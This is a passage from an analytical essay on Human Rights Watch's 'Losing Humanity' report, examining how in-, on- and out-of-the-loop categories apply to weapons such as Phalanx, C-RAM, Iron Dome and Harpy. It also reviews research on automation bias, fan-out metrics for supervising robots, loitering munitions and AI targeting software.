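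A narrower rule would prohibit weapons that no realistic crew could supervise. Some obstacles to supervision are built into the design, such as a firing sequence that is always too fast for a person to interrupt, or a screen that never shows the operator what the weapon has detected. Reviewers could find these before production began. The example of too little time fits this rule well when the designer sets the speed, but less well when the enemy does. The swarm of dozens of aircraft fits only if its design prevents more than one person from supervising it.

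## Where did the report place the weapons of 2012?

According to Human Rights Watch, no country had a fully autonomous weapon in 2012. The first chapter of "Losing Humanity" surveys the weapons that came closest, which Human Rights Watch calls precursors. Some are automatic weapons defense systems, which shoot down incoming missiles, rockets and shells. The others are border guns, a patrol vehicle and aircraft, some in service and some still prototypes. Human Rights Watch seldom states whether a weapon's operators are in, on or out of the loop, so readers have to infer this from the technical details and the definitions on page 2.

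### Defences against incoming fire

The US Navy first installed the Phalanx on a ship in 1980, as a last defence against anti-ship missiles. It combines radars with a 20mm gun that fires 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2021), a survey of 28 systems based on public sources, describes its automatic mode. The search radar detects a missile at ten miles, and the software starts tracking it and assigns it a priority. A second radar locks on at five miles. The gun opens fire at about two miles and continues until it has dealt with the missile. It then turns to the next threat or stops. The crew can override the system or run it in manual mode. They use automatic mode when they expect to have too little time to deliberate.

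Those distances can leave a crew more time than one would expect from the speed of the gun. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, takes about 43 seconds to get from ten miles to two, and about 16 seconds to get from five miles to two. At twice the speed of sound, the times are roughly 19 and 7 seconds. An alert crew might be able to stop a mistake in that time if it faced one missile, but probably not if it faced several. A missile that skims the waves may also not appear on radar until it is much closer than ten miles.

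The C-RAM (Counter Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar system) is a land-based version of the Phalanx that the United States first sent to bases in Iraq in 2005. Human Rights Watch cites reports that 22 C-RAMs had made more than 100 successful interceptions and given troops more than 2,000 warnings. Peter Singer, an American specialist in robotic warfare, put the system's success rate at 70 percent. Singer (2009) writes in *Robots at War* that people under artillery fire can only take cover at the last second, whereas the C-RAM detects the rounds by radar and automatically aims its guns at them.

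Germany developed the NBS Mantis to protect its bases in Afghanistan, and its air force received one in November 2012, the month "Losing Humanity" came out. The Mantis can detect a target about three kilometres away and, within 4.5 seconds, open fire with six 35mm guns at 1,000 rounds a minute. Human Rights Watch quoted a description of it as a system that the operator "only has to monitor", and noted that sources did not make clear whether the operator could also override it. This mattered because a weapon that nobody can override is out of the loop by definition. Watts and Bode later found that the crew can order a "rapid shutdown" if the Mantis picks the wrong target or the situation changes. Otherwise, once the crew has assessed what is in the air and decided to activate it, the Mantis runs without further human involvement.

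Israel's Iron Dome detects short-range rockets and artillery shells up to 70 kilometres away and destroys them with interceptor missiles. Human Rights Watch gives its reported success rate as more than 80 percent. A split second after detecting a rocket, the system sends a recommended response to an operator, who must decide immediately whether to give the command to fire. Iron Dome does not fire without that command, so by Human Rights Watch's description it is a human-in-the-loop weapon, although the report groups it with weapons that can fire by themselves.

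### Half a second to say no

The main difficulty for Human Rights Watch comes from a passage that it quotes itself, taken from Singer's *War of the Machines* (2010). Singer wrote that people contribute to the C-RAM's decisions mainly when they program it. While it is running, the operator "really only exercises veto power" and has half a second to use it, and few operators are willing to challenge what they see as the machine's better judgment. (Human Rights Watch links this reluctance to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine despite evidence that it is wrong.)

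Half a second is too short for an operator to work out what the radar has detected and decide whether to shoot at it. If Singer is right, the C-RAM has a human on the loop whose supervision is too limited to matter, which makes it a fully autonomous weapon under the definition on page 2. This situation also closely matches the example on page 46 of an operator with too little time to intervene.

Accounts differ, however, on what the operator does. Human Rights Watch also cites a US Army publication in which a human operator "certif[ies] the target" after the C-RAM has detected it. If the gun cannot fire without this certification, it is an in-the-loop weapon, and a rocket gets through when the operator is too slow. If the operator has only a veto, the gun fires unless the operator stops it in time. Singer (2009) wrote in *In the Loop?* that the C-RAM shoots down rockets and mortar fire "without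 human command", which agrees with his later remark about a veto but not with the Army's account. Perhaps the Army used different settings at different times, as navies do with the Phalanx. Human Rights Watch comments only that the certification would have to be almost instantaneous.

The half-second figure is also uncertain, because the quoted passage does not explain how Singer arrived at it or what event it is measured from. Human Rights Watch itself describes these defences less precisely, saying that operators have "a matter of seconds" to accept or override the computer's plan. It still quoted Singer's figure without disputing it, and it needed a reason for not counting the C-RAM as fully autonomous.

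### Border guns, aircraft and the Harpy

In 2010, South Korea installed SGR-1 sentry robots, which cost $200,000 each, along the Demilitarized Zone for testing. The stationary robots use heat and motion sensors to detect people up to two miles away by day and one mile by night. They alert a command centre, where soldiers can speak to the person detected and decide whether to fire the robot's machine gun or grenade launcher. Human Rights Watch wrote that the SGR-1 "cannot fire without a human command", but also quoted an engineering journal's report that it has an automatic mode "in which it can make the decision".

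Both statements can be true if the first describes how South Korea was using the SGR-1 and the second describes what the robot could do. In that case, the SGR-1 was an in-the-loop weapon in practice. But an out-of-the-loop weapon only has to be "capable of" acting without human input, and a robot with an automatic mode arguably is. On this reading, a fully autonomous weapon already existed in 2012 and was deployed facing North Korea.

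Israel's Sentry Tech guns, along its 60-kilometre border with Gaza, are simpler to classify. They detect movement and signal a distant facility, where soldiers evaluate the data and decide whether to fire a heavy machine gun with a range of 1 to 1.5 kilometres. The Guardium, an unmanned vehicle that patrolled the same border, is harder to classify. It could follow programmed routes and react to unexpected events by itself, but its category depends on whether it could also fire a weapon without an order.

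The report makes the same confusion with the X-47B, an experimental jet that the US Navy was developing to operate from aircraft carriers. Human Rights Watch classified it as on-the-loop because an operator monitored the aircraft while it flew a programmed mission. But the three categories concern selecting targets and using force, and the X-47B carried no weapons. A plane can land itself on a ship and still need a person's permission to drop a bomb. There was some reason for concern about the next step, since Singer reported in *Robots at War* that prototypes of unmanned fighters had already launched guided missiles and, in one war game, had autonomously detected, attacked and destroyed unexpected threats.

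Britain's Taranis was another unarmed prototype of a combat aircraft. Britain planned to keep a human in the loop, and the Ministry of Defence said in 2011 that it "currently has no intention" of developing systems that operate without human intervention in the chain of command and control.

Of these weapons, the Israeli Harpy fits Human Rights Watch's account worst. It is a small unmanned aircraft with an explosive warhead. Its crew launches it towards an area, where it circles until it detects a hostile radar signal, then dives into the radar and explodes. The crew chooses the area and the type of signal, but nobody chooses or approves the individual radar. That makes it an out-of-the-loop weapon, and it was already in service, but Human Rights Watch included it in a group of weapons that "currently retain humans in or on the loop". Human Rights Watch also wrote that every weapon in the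 group would be able to target humans, which is an odd description of a weapon that homes in on radar signals, although there may well be people near the radar.

The table applies the definition on page 2 strictly, without an exception for defensive weapons.

| System | Human role in 2012 | Human Rights Watch's label | Result of a strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Crew can override it in automatic mode | Automatic defence | Fully autonomous when the crew has no time to judge |
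| C-RAM | Operator certifies the target, or has half a second to veto | Automatic defence | Fully autonomous if Singer is right, in-the-loop if the Army is |
| Iron Dome | Operator must order each launch, almost at once | Automatic defence | In-the-loop, though approval may be nominal |
| Mantis | Crew activates it, monitors it and can shut it down | Automatic defence | On-the-loop, and possibly fully autonomous given the 4.5 seconds |
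| SGR-1 | Soldiers decide whether to fire | Other precursor | In-the-loop as used, arguably fully autonomous by capability |
| Sentry Tech | Soldiers decide whether to fire | Other precursor | In-the-loop |
| Guardium | Operators oversee its patrols | Other precursor | Unclear, because the category depends on who fires |
| X-47B | Operator monitors the flight | Other precursor | None yet, because it is unarmed |
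| Taranis | Planned human control of any attack | Other precursor | None yet, in-the-loop if built as planned |
| Harpy | None after launch | Other precursor | Out-of-the-loop, so fully autonomous |

These results make it hard to claim that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. They also conflict with the same chapter's statement that "today's robotic weapons" require human intervention before they take any lethal action. That was true of the Predator and the Sentry Tech guns, but not of the Harpy or of a Phalanx in automatic mode.

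### Automatic or autonomous?

Human Rights Watch classed the defensive systems as automatic. "Technically, they fall short of being fully autonomous," it wrote, citing a distinction by Noel Sharkey. In Sharkey's definition, an automatic robot, such as a robot arm painting a car, carries out a pre-programmed sequence in a structured environment. An autonomous robot also follows a program, but it works in open and unstructured environments and uses sensor data to adjust its movements.

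The difference is real in a factory, where the owner controls what comes down the line. If only cars reach the arm, it doesn't matter that the arm cannot recognise anything else. But nobody has that control over the sky around a warship, where the enemy decides what arrives and when, and friendly or civilian aircraft may also be present. The Phalanx also constantly uses radar data to adjust its aim, as Sharkey expects of an autonomous robot. Human Rights Watch even quotes the US Navy's description of the Phalanx as "autonomously performing" every step from searching for a target to checking that it has destroyed it.

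Sharkey's distinction works better as a matter of degree. The air just above the open ocean contains far fewer things than a city street, and an object that flies low and very fast towards a warship is probably a missile. Software can identify it by speed and direction, without interpreting anyone's intentions. But how simple the environment is depends on where the crew switches the weapon on. The United States used the land-based Phalanx to defend Baghdad's Green Zone, in the middle of a large city.

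Singer's example of what can happen when a weapon's surroundings change is the US Navy's Aegis system, which coordinates a ship's defences against missiles and aircraft. Aegis was built to fight Soviet bombers over the open North Atlantic, but in 1988 the USS Vincennes was using it in the Persian Gulf, where there was heavy civilian air traffic. According to Singer, the system displayed an Iranian airliner as a fighter, and the crew authorised the attack that killed all 290 people on board. Aegis was in its least autonomous mode at the time. The danger came partly from using the system in a much less orderly place than its designers had in mind, and having a human give the command did not remove that danger.

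During a controlled exercise in 1996, a Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yugiri locked onto an American plane instead of the practice target it was towing, and destroyed the plane. Watts and Bode cite a review board's finding that the gun was under manual control and that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire too early.

The larger problem is that Sharkey distinguishes automatic weapons by their programming and surroundings, whereas the loop categories sort weapons by what people do. A weapon can therefore be both automatic and out of the loop. A landmine, for instance, makes one simple response when someone steps on it, and nobody can override it. Human Rights Watch had campaigned to ban landmines, so it clearly did not think that simple programming made an unsupervised weapon acceptable. The report also defines autonomy on page 2 as the ability to operate without human supervision,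 which a defensive gun can have anywhere. It does not say there that a fully autonomous weapon has to operate in an open environment.

### Stationary, defensive and aimed at munitions

Besides calling these defences "automatic", Human Rights Watch said they seem less dangerous to civilians because they are stationary, defensive and designed to destroy munitions. The first two reasons explain little of the distinction it drew. A Phalanx travels with its ship, while the SGR-1 and Sentry Tech guns stay in one place and guard a border, yet Human Rights Watch considered the border guns potentially more dangerous. The third reason does separate the two groups, because the border guns can shoot at people.

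The nature of the target is a much better reason. Nobody is inside a mortar round, so the system doesn't have to tell a soldier from a civilian or recognise an attempt to surrender. Delay is also dangerous, because the round may kill the people beneath it. It can therefore be sensible to let the gun fire unless the operator objects, even if there is almost no time to do so. The case against fully autonomous weapons starts from the need for human judgment about whom to kill, and shooting down a rocket requires little of that judgment.

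This would justify exempting the C-RAM when it fires at mortar rounds, but it would not show that the C-RAM is well supervised or lacks autonomy. Human Rights Watch could have said that some fully autonomous weapons are acceptable because of what they shoot at, but it had already defined the term to cover only weapons that should be banned.

The exemption would also have to be narrower than the list of weapons in "Losing Humanity". Human Rights Watch mentions that the Phalanx can fire at threatening aircraft and newer models can engage helicopters and small gunboats, all of which may carry people. According to Watts and Bode, the newer version has control stations where operators can see and identify such targets before firing, so operators have a larger role when more judgment is needed. Watts and Bode also note that an updated version of Russia's AK-630M, a naval gun comparable to the Phalanx,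 is advertised as able to kill exposed troops on the shore. Crews can aim the AK-630M at shore targets themselves, but the example shows that a gun made for missile defence may have other uses.

Human Rights Watch also warned that shrapnel from even a successful interception over a populated area can injure civilians. It concluded that automatic defences "warrant further study" and that the concerns they raise would grow with full autonomy. It did not say outright whether the ban should apply to them.

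### Would the ban have covered Iron Dome?

This omission led to an argument within two weeks. Benjamin Wittes, editor of the American national security law blog Lawfare, opposed a preemptive ban, arguing that robots might one day protect civilians better than people do. In *Does Human Rights Watch Prefer Disproportionate and Indiscriminate Humans* (1 December 2012), he used missile defence as an example. He asked what would follow if human involvement merely slowed down systems like Iron Dome, and they could protect civilians better "if left unsupervised". He was asking about a fully automated system, and did not say that the ban would cover Iron Dome as it then worked.

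Tom Malinowski of Human Rights Watch took it the same way, referring to "a possible future version" of Iron Dome. In a reply that Wittes published on 6 December as *Tom Malinowski Responds on Lethal Autonomous Systems* (2012), Malinowski denied that Human Rights Watch had called for a ban on automated defences against "unmanned objects like incoming missiles". He said the debate was about whether robots should be able to decide to launch attacks that kill people.

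Wittes welcomed the statement that Human Rights Watch had no problem with purely defensive systems, but thought it would surprise anyone who had read the report. He quoted the recommendation on pages 46 and 47, which makes no exception for missile defence and covers weapons whose operators lack the time to override them. He also quoted the discussion of automatic defences on pages 12 and 13, including Singer's remark that an operator has only half a second to override them, as evidence that the group was worried about such systems.

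Wittes was right that the recommendation contained no such exception. Although page 46 refers to "lethal force", and destroying an empty rocket is not lethal, the example about overriding a computer mentions only "a target". His other quotation is less fair because it leaves out the preceding paragraph, where Human Rights Watch says that these systems are not fully autonomous and should be classed as automatic.

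Malinowski could have cited that paragraph, but he based the exemption on whether anyone was inside the target, not on whether the weapon worked in a structured environment. His test is easier to apply and gives different results. It would exempt a Phalanx that fires at missiles but not one that fires by itself at a crewed helicopter. Malinowski seems to have accepted this kind of consequence, since he also wanted a human controller to approve any torpedo launch by an unmanned submarine.

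### What the April 2013 review exempted

In April 2013, Human Rights Watch reviewed the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which regulated human-supervised weapons more lightly than unsupervised ones. Human Rights Watch wrote that this lighter regulation matched its own position and the Harvard clinic's, since neither group expected supervised weapons to count as fully autonomous or to come under the ban.

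Taken alone, that sentence would exempt every weapon with a human supervisor, even one whose supervisor has half a second to act. It would also contradict the definition on page 2, which counts some supervised weapons as fully autonomous.

The exemption probably covers only supervised weapons in the defensive role that the Pentagon had described. Human Rights Watch had just noted that the directive limited supervised weapons to local defence and to targets other than people. "When used in this way," it wrote, they are comparable to automatic weapons defense systems such as Phalanx, C-RAM and Iron Dome. It then repeated Sharkey's distinction as the reason such systems did not seem to raise the same concerns.

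Even on this reading, the limits differ from Malinowski's. He had exempted systems that fire at unmanned objects, whereas the review refers to "materiel targets", meaning equipment rather than people. A helicopter is equipment, but shooting it down may kill its crew. The review does not explain whether a Phalanx in automatic mode would be exempt if it shot one down. The review also expressed less concern about automatic defences than "Losing Humanity" had, and did not repeat the worries about half-second vetoes and falling shrapnel.

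Two other passages make it unlikely that Human Rights Watch had decided to accept all supervised weapons. The review's terminology section still counts badly supervised weapons as fully autonomous. Human Rights Watch also criticised the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", asking whether a single operator managing a dozen on-the-loop weapons could meet that standard. It would have had little reason to ask this if it thought having a supervisor was enough.

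## How well can people supervise weapons that choose targets?

"Losing Humanity" assumes that an override can be useless in practice, but it offers little evidence for this. Its evidence on whether operators would challenge a machine is a citation on automation bias and Singer's remark about the half-second veto. Its evidence on swarms is an article in which only Sharkey clearly doubted that one person could supervise several robots. Psychologists and engineers have studied both questions in more detail, and some of the engineering research was already available in 2012.

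### Do people follow a machine that is wrong?

The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when the machine is more reliable. Automation bias may lead an operator to let a mistaken attack go ahead, while algorithm aversion may lead them to stop a sound interception or replace a correct identification with a wrong one.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university and had taken the same test in nine countries in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then heard a recommendation from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change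 their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct.

In the easier rounds, participants could check the advice against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. These percentages seem to include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which the AI was wrong, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. Even these rates may understate how often people give up a correct answer, because someone who has already made the same mistake as the AI cannot switch to it.

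The cadets also took account of how well tested their adviser was. They changed 8.5 percent of their answers when the adviser, human or AI, had "undergone extensive testing and training", but only 4.6 percent when testing was still under way. The public made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues think that West Point's training may explain the cadets' better results, but the groups differed in other ways. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly. The public identified only 52 percent, little better than chance, so they had good reason to take advice. A gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they did not assign training at random, so they could not show that training caused it.

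The evidence of algorithm aversion in this experiment is harder to interpret. The cadets reportedly rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent. The paper describes these as trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in 44 percent of rounds, would produce about 519 trials with advice of any kind, and the calculation uses 516. It therefore seems to include participants whose first answer was correct and matched the AI's. They had no reason to change their answers, so counting them as rejecting advice would greatly inflate the figure.

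The 702 members of the public came from a larger survey of 9,000 adults. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used the full survey to examine how people's background in AI affected their reliance on it. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after its advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent among people with a moderate background and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that the rate was highest in the middle group because a little knowledge makes people overconfident. However, these rates include switches to correct answers, so they don't show how often AI misled people.

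### When the operator cannot check

People deferred to a robot far more often in the simulated drone operation described in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight pictures of places for about two-thirds of a second each. A symbol on each picture marked the people there as enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to identify the missing symbol from memory. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they then decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

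The first experiment had 135 participants. When the robot disagreed, they reversed 58.3 percent of their identifications, and in 61.9 percent of cases their decision about the missile went against their first identification. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 percent to 53.8 percent. It would have fallen to about 46 percent if they had been equally likely to change right and wrong answers, but they were more likely to change wrong ones. People who kept their answers had also been more confident in them (66 out of 100) than those who changed theirs (49). In a second experiment, with on-screen robots that varied in how human they looked, participants again reversed most of their decisions when the robot disagreed.

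The rates from the two experiments are not directly comparable, because Holbrook and colleagues counted every disagreement, including those in which the robot was right. The participants and advisers also differed. Another important difference is that the people identifying aircraft could look at the evidence again, whereas those in the drone simulation had to rely on their memory of a symbol. Holbrook and colleagues deliberately made the task ambiguous and did not intend it to reproduce real military procedures. Their experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often drone crews defer to machines, but it suggests what may happen when a crew has no good way to check a machine's advice.

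Another experiment shows how strongly a machine's suggestion can influence people who have little other information. In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, participants tried to identify a terrorist among several people. None of those working without AI advice chose person C. When the researchers told another group that an AI had identified C, most still chose someone else, but 35 percent chose C. All of those who did said they trusted the AI, and several wrote that AI does not make mistakes.

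None of these experiments tested a veto. In the aircraft and drone experiments, participants had to give their own answer before receiving the machine's. On the sentry gun's veto setting, the operator sees the machine's choice first and need not form an independent view. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure failures to act, the mistakes that matter most for a veto. They also cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. If this applies to weapons, an operator may be least watchful with a gun that is almost always right.

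### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate accidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn partly blame failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its "Identification Friend or Foe" system, which was supposed to help distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. They describe a complicated series of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. An established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made the accidents more likely.

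This supports Human Rights Watch's concern more strongly than a laboratory result would, because real crews were using a real weapon and the aircraft belonged to their own side. But the crews' organisation had made reliance on automation normal, so the cause was not simply that individual soldiers trusted a computer too much. Giving each operator more time would not necessarily have corrected that, and the supervision could have counted as adequate under a rule about response times. Better training, clearer displays and different default settings might have helped more.

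The accidents do not show how often Patriot crews corrected their systems, because a crew's decision not to shoot down an aircraft attracts much less attention. But they point to a problem with Malinowski's proposal to exempt missile defences. Limiting a weapon to unmanned targets protects aircrews only if the weapon can tell an aircraft from a missile.

Human judgment can also make matters worse. In Singer's account of the USS Vincennes, the Aegis system displayed an Iranian airliner as a fighter. Kahn and colleagues instead say that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own mistaken judgment. If they are right, this was algorithm aversion, and the 290 people on board would have been safer if the crew had trusted Aegis.

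### How many vehicles can one person manage?

Engineers use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), called it a measure of the "leverage of human attention" and calculated it by dividing the time a robot stays usefully active after an instruction by the time an operator spends on each robot.

A version by Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, uses two quantities. Neglect time is how long an operator can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back to peak performance, including the time it takes to understand its situation. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, also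 examined a version that includes waiting time, when a robot needs help but the operator is busy or has not noticed:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Suppose each vehicle can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention. While one vehicle works alone, the operator can attend to six others, for a total of seven. If each vehicle also waits 5 seconds for attention, each takes up 15 of the 60 seconds instead of 10, so the operator can attend to only four others, for a total of five.

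The last two rows of this table change one quantity at a time from the first row.

| Case | Neglect time | Interaction time | Waiting time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No waiting | 60 seconds | 10 seconds | 0 seconds | 7 |
| Some waiting | 60 seconds | 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 5 |
| More independent vehicles | 600 seconds | 10 seconds | 0 seconds | 61 |
| Hastier operator | 60 seconds | 1 second | 0 seconds | 61 |

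These last rows show why a high fan-out is not evidence of good supervision. Fan-out can be high because the vehicles need less help, or because the operator gives each one almost no thought. A weapon that found and attacked targets efficiently for a whole day without help would have a very long neglect time, so one person could "manage" thousands of them. But the number would be that high because the weapons could keep working without a supervisor, whether or not anyone judged their attacks. Human Rights Watch's question is how many attacks a person can assess before they happen, and fan-out does not measure that.

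Fan-out also relies on averages. If a sentry gun raises one alert an hour and the operator takes eight seconds to judge it, the formula without waiting time gives a fan-out of 451. Yet when three guns raise alerts at once, as at the fence, the operator can judge only one alert in time. The other two guns fire without the operator's judgment, whereas a delivery robot would wait for it.

Even for ordinary tasks, the formula gives an upper limit for identical robots that work independently. Crandall and Cummings tested it with 12 people, who directed two, four, six or eight simulated robots through a maze for eight minutes at a time. The operator had to find a city on a map before a robot could collect each object. The number of objects collected stopped rising at six robots, but teams of six and eight left more robots in the maze when time ran out. Operators became worse at choosing which robot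 to help as the team grew. The researchers put the actual fan-out at four to six.

None of the four methods the researchers compared predicted this result consistently. When the formula left out waiting time, it gave higher estimates for measurements taken from larger teams of robots, partly because operators with few robots kept stepping in unnecessarily. Estimates that included waiting time were steadier but too low. The researchers warned that their results would not carry over to real robots.

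Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, later found the opposite error, with the two most common models overestimating how many robots a person can manage. They argue that neglect time combines how long a robot can work alone with how long its operator thinks it can. Olsen and Wood had similarly noticed that people who did not trust their robots gave them shorter tasks and intervened early. For someone supervising weapons, such caution reduces the number of vehicles but may improve the supervision, and too much trust would have the opposite effect.

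These studies don't support Sharkey's limit of one robot per person as a general rule, but they give some reason to doubt that one person could supervise dozens of aircraft if each needed a separate judgment about a target. One person can direct far more aircraft if they share instructions. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* explains that sending a single command to many robots increases fan-out by reducing the time an operator spends on each. This makes sense for an order to search a valley, but an order to attack whatever they find there would save time by leaving the choice of each target to the machines.

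Engineers still use fan-out to plan drone fleets. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of inspection drones, used it to help choose fleet sizes of 5, 10 and 15. Pilots sometimes had to take manual control after a collision warning or the loss of a GPS signal. These interventions took about 38 seconds on average, including 5 seconds to grasp the situation. Inspecting buildings is a different task from judging targets, but those 5 seconds alone are ten times the half-second that Singer reported for the C-RAM.

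Military research has aimed at much larger groups. According to *GURU* (2026), the Pentagon's research agency DARPA reported in 2019 that military drones normally needed at least one operator each. Its CODE programme showed that one mission commander could supervise several cooperating aircraft, and in another programme DARPA considered teams of up to 250 air and ground robots. Some CODE trials took place with communications offline. Aircraft that can work without contact are useful when an enemy jams radio signals, but a commander cannot veto their attacks while contact is lost.

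### Drones that find their own targets

The Israeli Harpy, which circles until it finds a radar to attack, was an early loitering munition. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, by Bode and Watts, examines 24 such weapons and their use in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. The number of countries making loitering munitions rose from fewer than 10 in 2017 to almost 24 by mid-2022.

Most manufacturers describe their loitering munitions as in-the-loop weapons, because an operator must authorise the strike after the system identifies a target. Bode and Watts found that operators may not always be able to check the target visually before authorising the strike. The drone simulation suggests that people who cannot check a machine's answers may accept them even when they are no better than chance. An operator who must authorise a strike has more power than someone with half a second to press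 "stop", but may have no better idea of what the weapon is about to hit.

Some manufacturers also hint that their weapons could attack without human approval. A UN panel reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 munitions in Libya may have been "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator. If they selected their own targets in that mode, they were out-of-the-loop weapons. The panel's wording does not establish whether anyone used them this way.

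Losing a connection does not always make a weapon autonomous in this sense. If an operator picks out a particular tank and the drone steers itself through the last few hundred metres, a person has selected the target, as with a guided missile. The operator may still be unable to call off the attack if a civilian car pulls up beside the tank. But if the drone can switch to another tank on the way, the operator no longer decides what it attacks.

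### Software that recommends targets

Other AI systems recommend targets but don't fire weapons. The US military's Maven Smart System, for example, combines data and uses computer vision to help people find targets. No attack follows unless someone acts on a recommendation, so an attack based on one can have a human in the loop at every stage, even if the human adds very little. The danger is that people will approve recommendations carelessly, not that they will veto an attack too late.

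Such software can greatly change the workload. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, 20 people in a US Army corps used Maven to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. In the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days to reach them. Commanders could have more time for judgment if they used the time saved to study each target, or less if they used it to attack more targets.

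According to Kahn and colleagues, software of this kind was a key part of how the United States attacked thousands of Iranian targets in a short period. That pace does not show how long anyone spent reviewing each target. A force that struck 1,000 targets in a day would average one every 86 seconds, but ten teams working in parallel could spend more than 14 minutes on each, and planners might have studied some targets long before the war. Some reviews could also have taken only a few seconds. Judging the quality of supervision would require knowing how long reviewers spent on each target, what information they had and how often they rejected a recommendation.

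*Signals in the Noise* (2026) refers to cases in which officers approved a targeting system's output in as little as twenty seconds. In these cases, the officers mainly confirmed a demographic characteristic and did not examine why the system had chosen the target. An officer who does only this is not checking whether the person is a combatant. The paper's sources for these cases include Human Rights Watch.

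Citing a later Washington Post investigation, Kahn and colleagues argue that early reports about Lavender, software that Israel used in Gaza to generate possible targets, were probably wrong to say that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that its commanders were willing to accept. If officers were rushing, they needed more time and better information, but if commanders had knowingly accepted a certain rate of mistaken identifications, an officer could spend an hour on each name and still approve strikes on the wrong people.

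## How did the categories support the call for a preemptive ban?

"Losing Humanity" calls on states to agree on a binding treaty against the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, pass national laws to the same effect, and review any technology that could lead to such weapons from the earliest stage. It asks roboticists to draw up a professional code of conduct so that people who design autonomous robotic weapons consider the legal and ethical problems throughout. The code could cover work that a treaty would miss, such as vision software that an engineer writes for a robot with no weapon in mind but that an army may later put into one.

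Human Rights Watch explained on pages 46 and 47 that a treaty "would ensure that firing decisions are made by humans". This reason separates in-the-loop weapons from all the others. When the sentry gun is set to fire unless its operator vetoes the shot, it fires even if the operator does nothing, and an operator who does nothing has not necessarily decided anything. Taken literally, the reason would justify a ban on every on-the-loop weapon that can shoot at people, but the recommendation covers only those with too little supervision.

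### Drones out, nominal supervisors in

The United States and Britain were already flying armed drones in 2012. Drone crews decide when to fire, so the aircraft counted as in-the-loop weapons and fell outside the proposed ban. Human Rights Watch could therefore ask both governments for a treaty without asking them to give up the drones they were using in Afghanistan.

Charli Carpenter thought the report sharpened the campaign's message. Writing on Duck of Minerva on the day of the release, she said that earlier arguments had included robots' inability to distinguish civilians from combatants, the danger of more frequent wars, and a human right to be killed only by other humans. She credited Human Rights Watch with distinguishing clearly between the three categories. She also approved of its focus on protecting civilians, which she thought was the theme most likely to persuade humanitarian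 lawyers and armed forces.

A commenter called Mark predicted that this focus would lead to codes of ethics and a slow, cautious introduction of the weapons rather than a treaty. He also wanted a treaty to restrict drones. Carpenter replied that experienced campaigners choose the part of an argument that will work on a particular audience, and that Human Rights Watch's mandate ties it to human rights and humanitarian law. She praised the definitions as a tactic but did not examine whether they worked as definitions.

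The categories also allowed Human Rights Watch to call the ban preemptive. In May 2014 it still wrote that fully autonomous weapons "do not yet exist", although the Israeli Harpy met its definition of an out-of-the-loop weapon. Other supporters of a ban dropped the claim. Rosert and Sauer wrote in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that such weapons already existed in limited applications, and that the Harpy was probably the best example.

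Opponents used the same claim to argue against the ban. Schmitt argued that if no such weapon had gone beyond the design stage, it was too early to judge one, and states were unlikely to give up something whose military value they did not yet understand. He knew of only one modern precedent for banning a weapon before anyone had fielded it, the 1995 protocol on lasers that blind permanently. He thought states had given up very little by accepting that ban, because lasers that blind temporarily can generally do the same job.

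Tom Malinowski of Human Rights Watch argued for acting quickly in the reply that Wittes published. He expected that countries would be able to build usable autonomous weapons long before the weapons could follow the law, and that each country that deployed them would put pressure on its rivals. Like Goose, he thought that waiting would make a ban much harder to win. Schmitt's prediction about states, even if correct, does not refute this argument, because states that will not accept a ban early may be even less willing later.

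The rule about limited supervision closed a loophole. If the ban covered only unsupervised weapons, an army could give one soldier a "stop" button for fifty guns and declare all fifty to be on the loop. But the rule also meant that Human Rights Watch needed reasons for banning badly supervised weapons as well as unsupervised ones, and most of its arguments refer to "fully autonomous weapons" without separating the two.

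### Which weapons does each argument reach?

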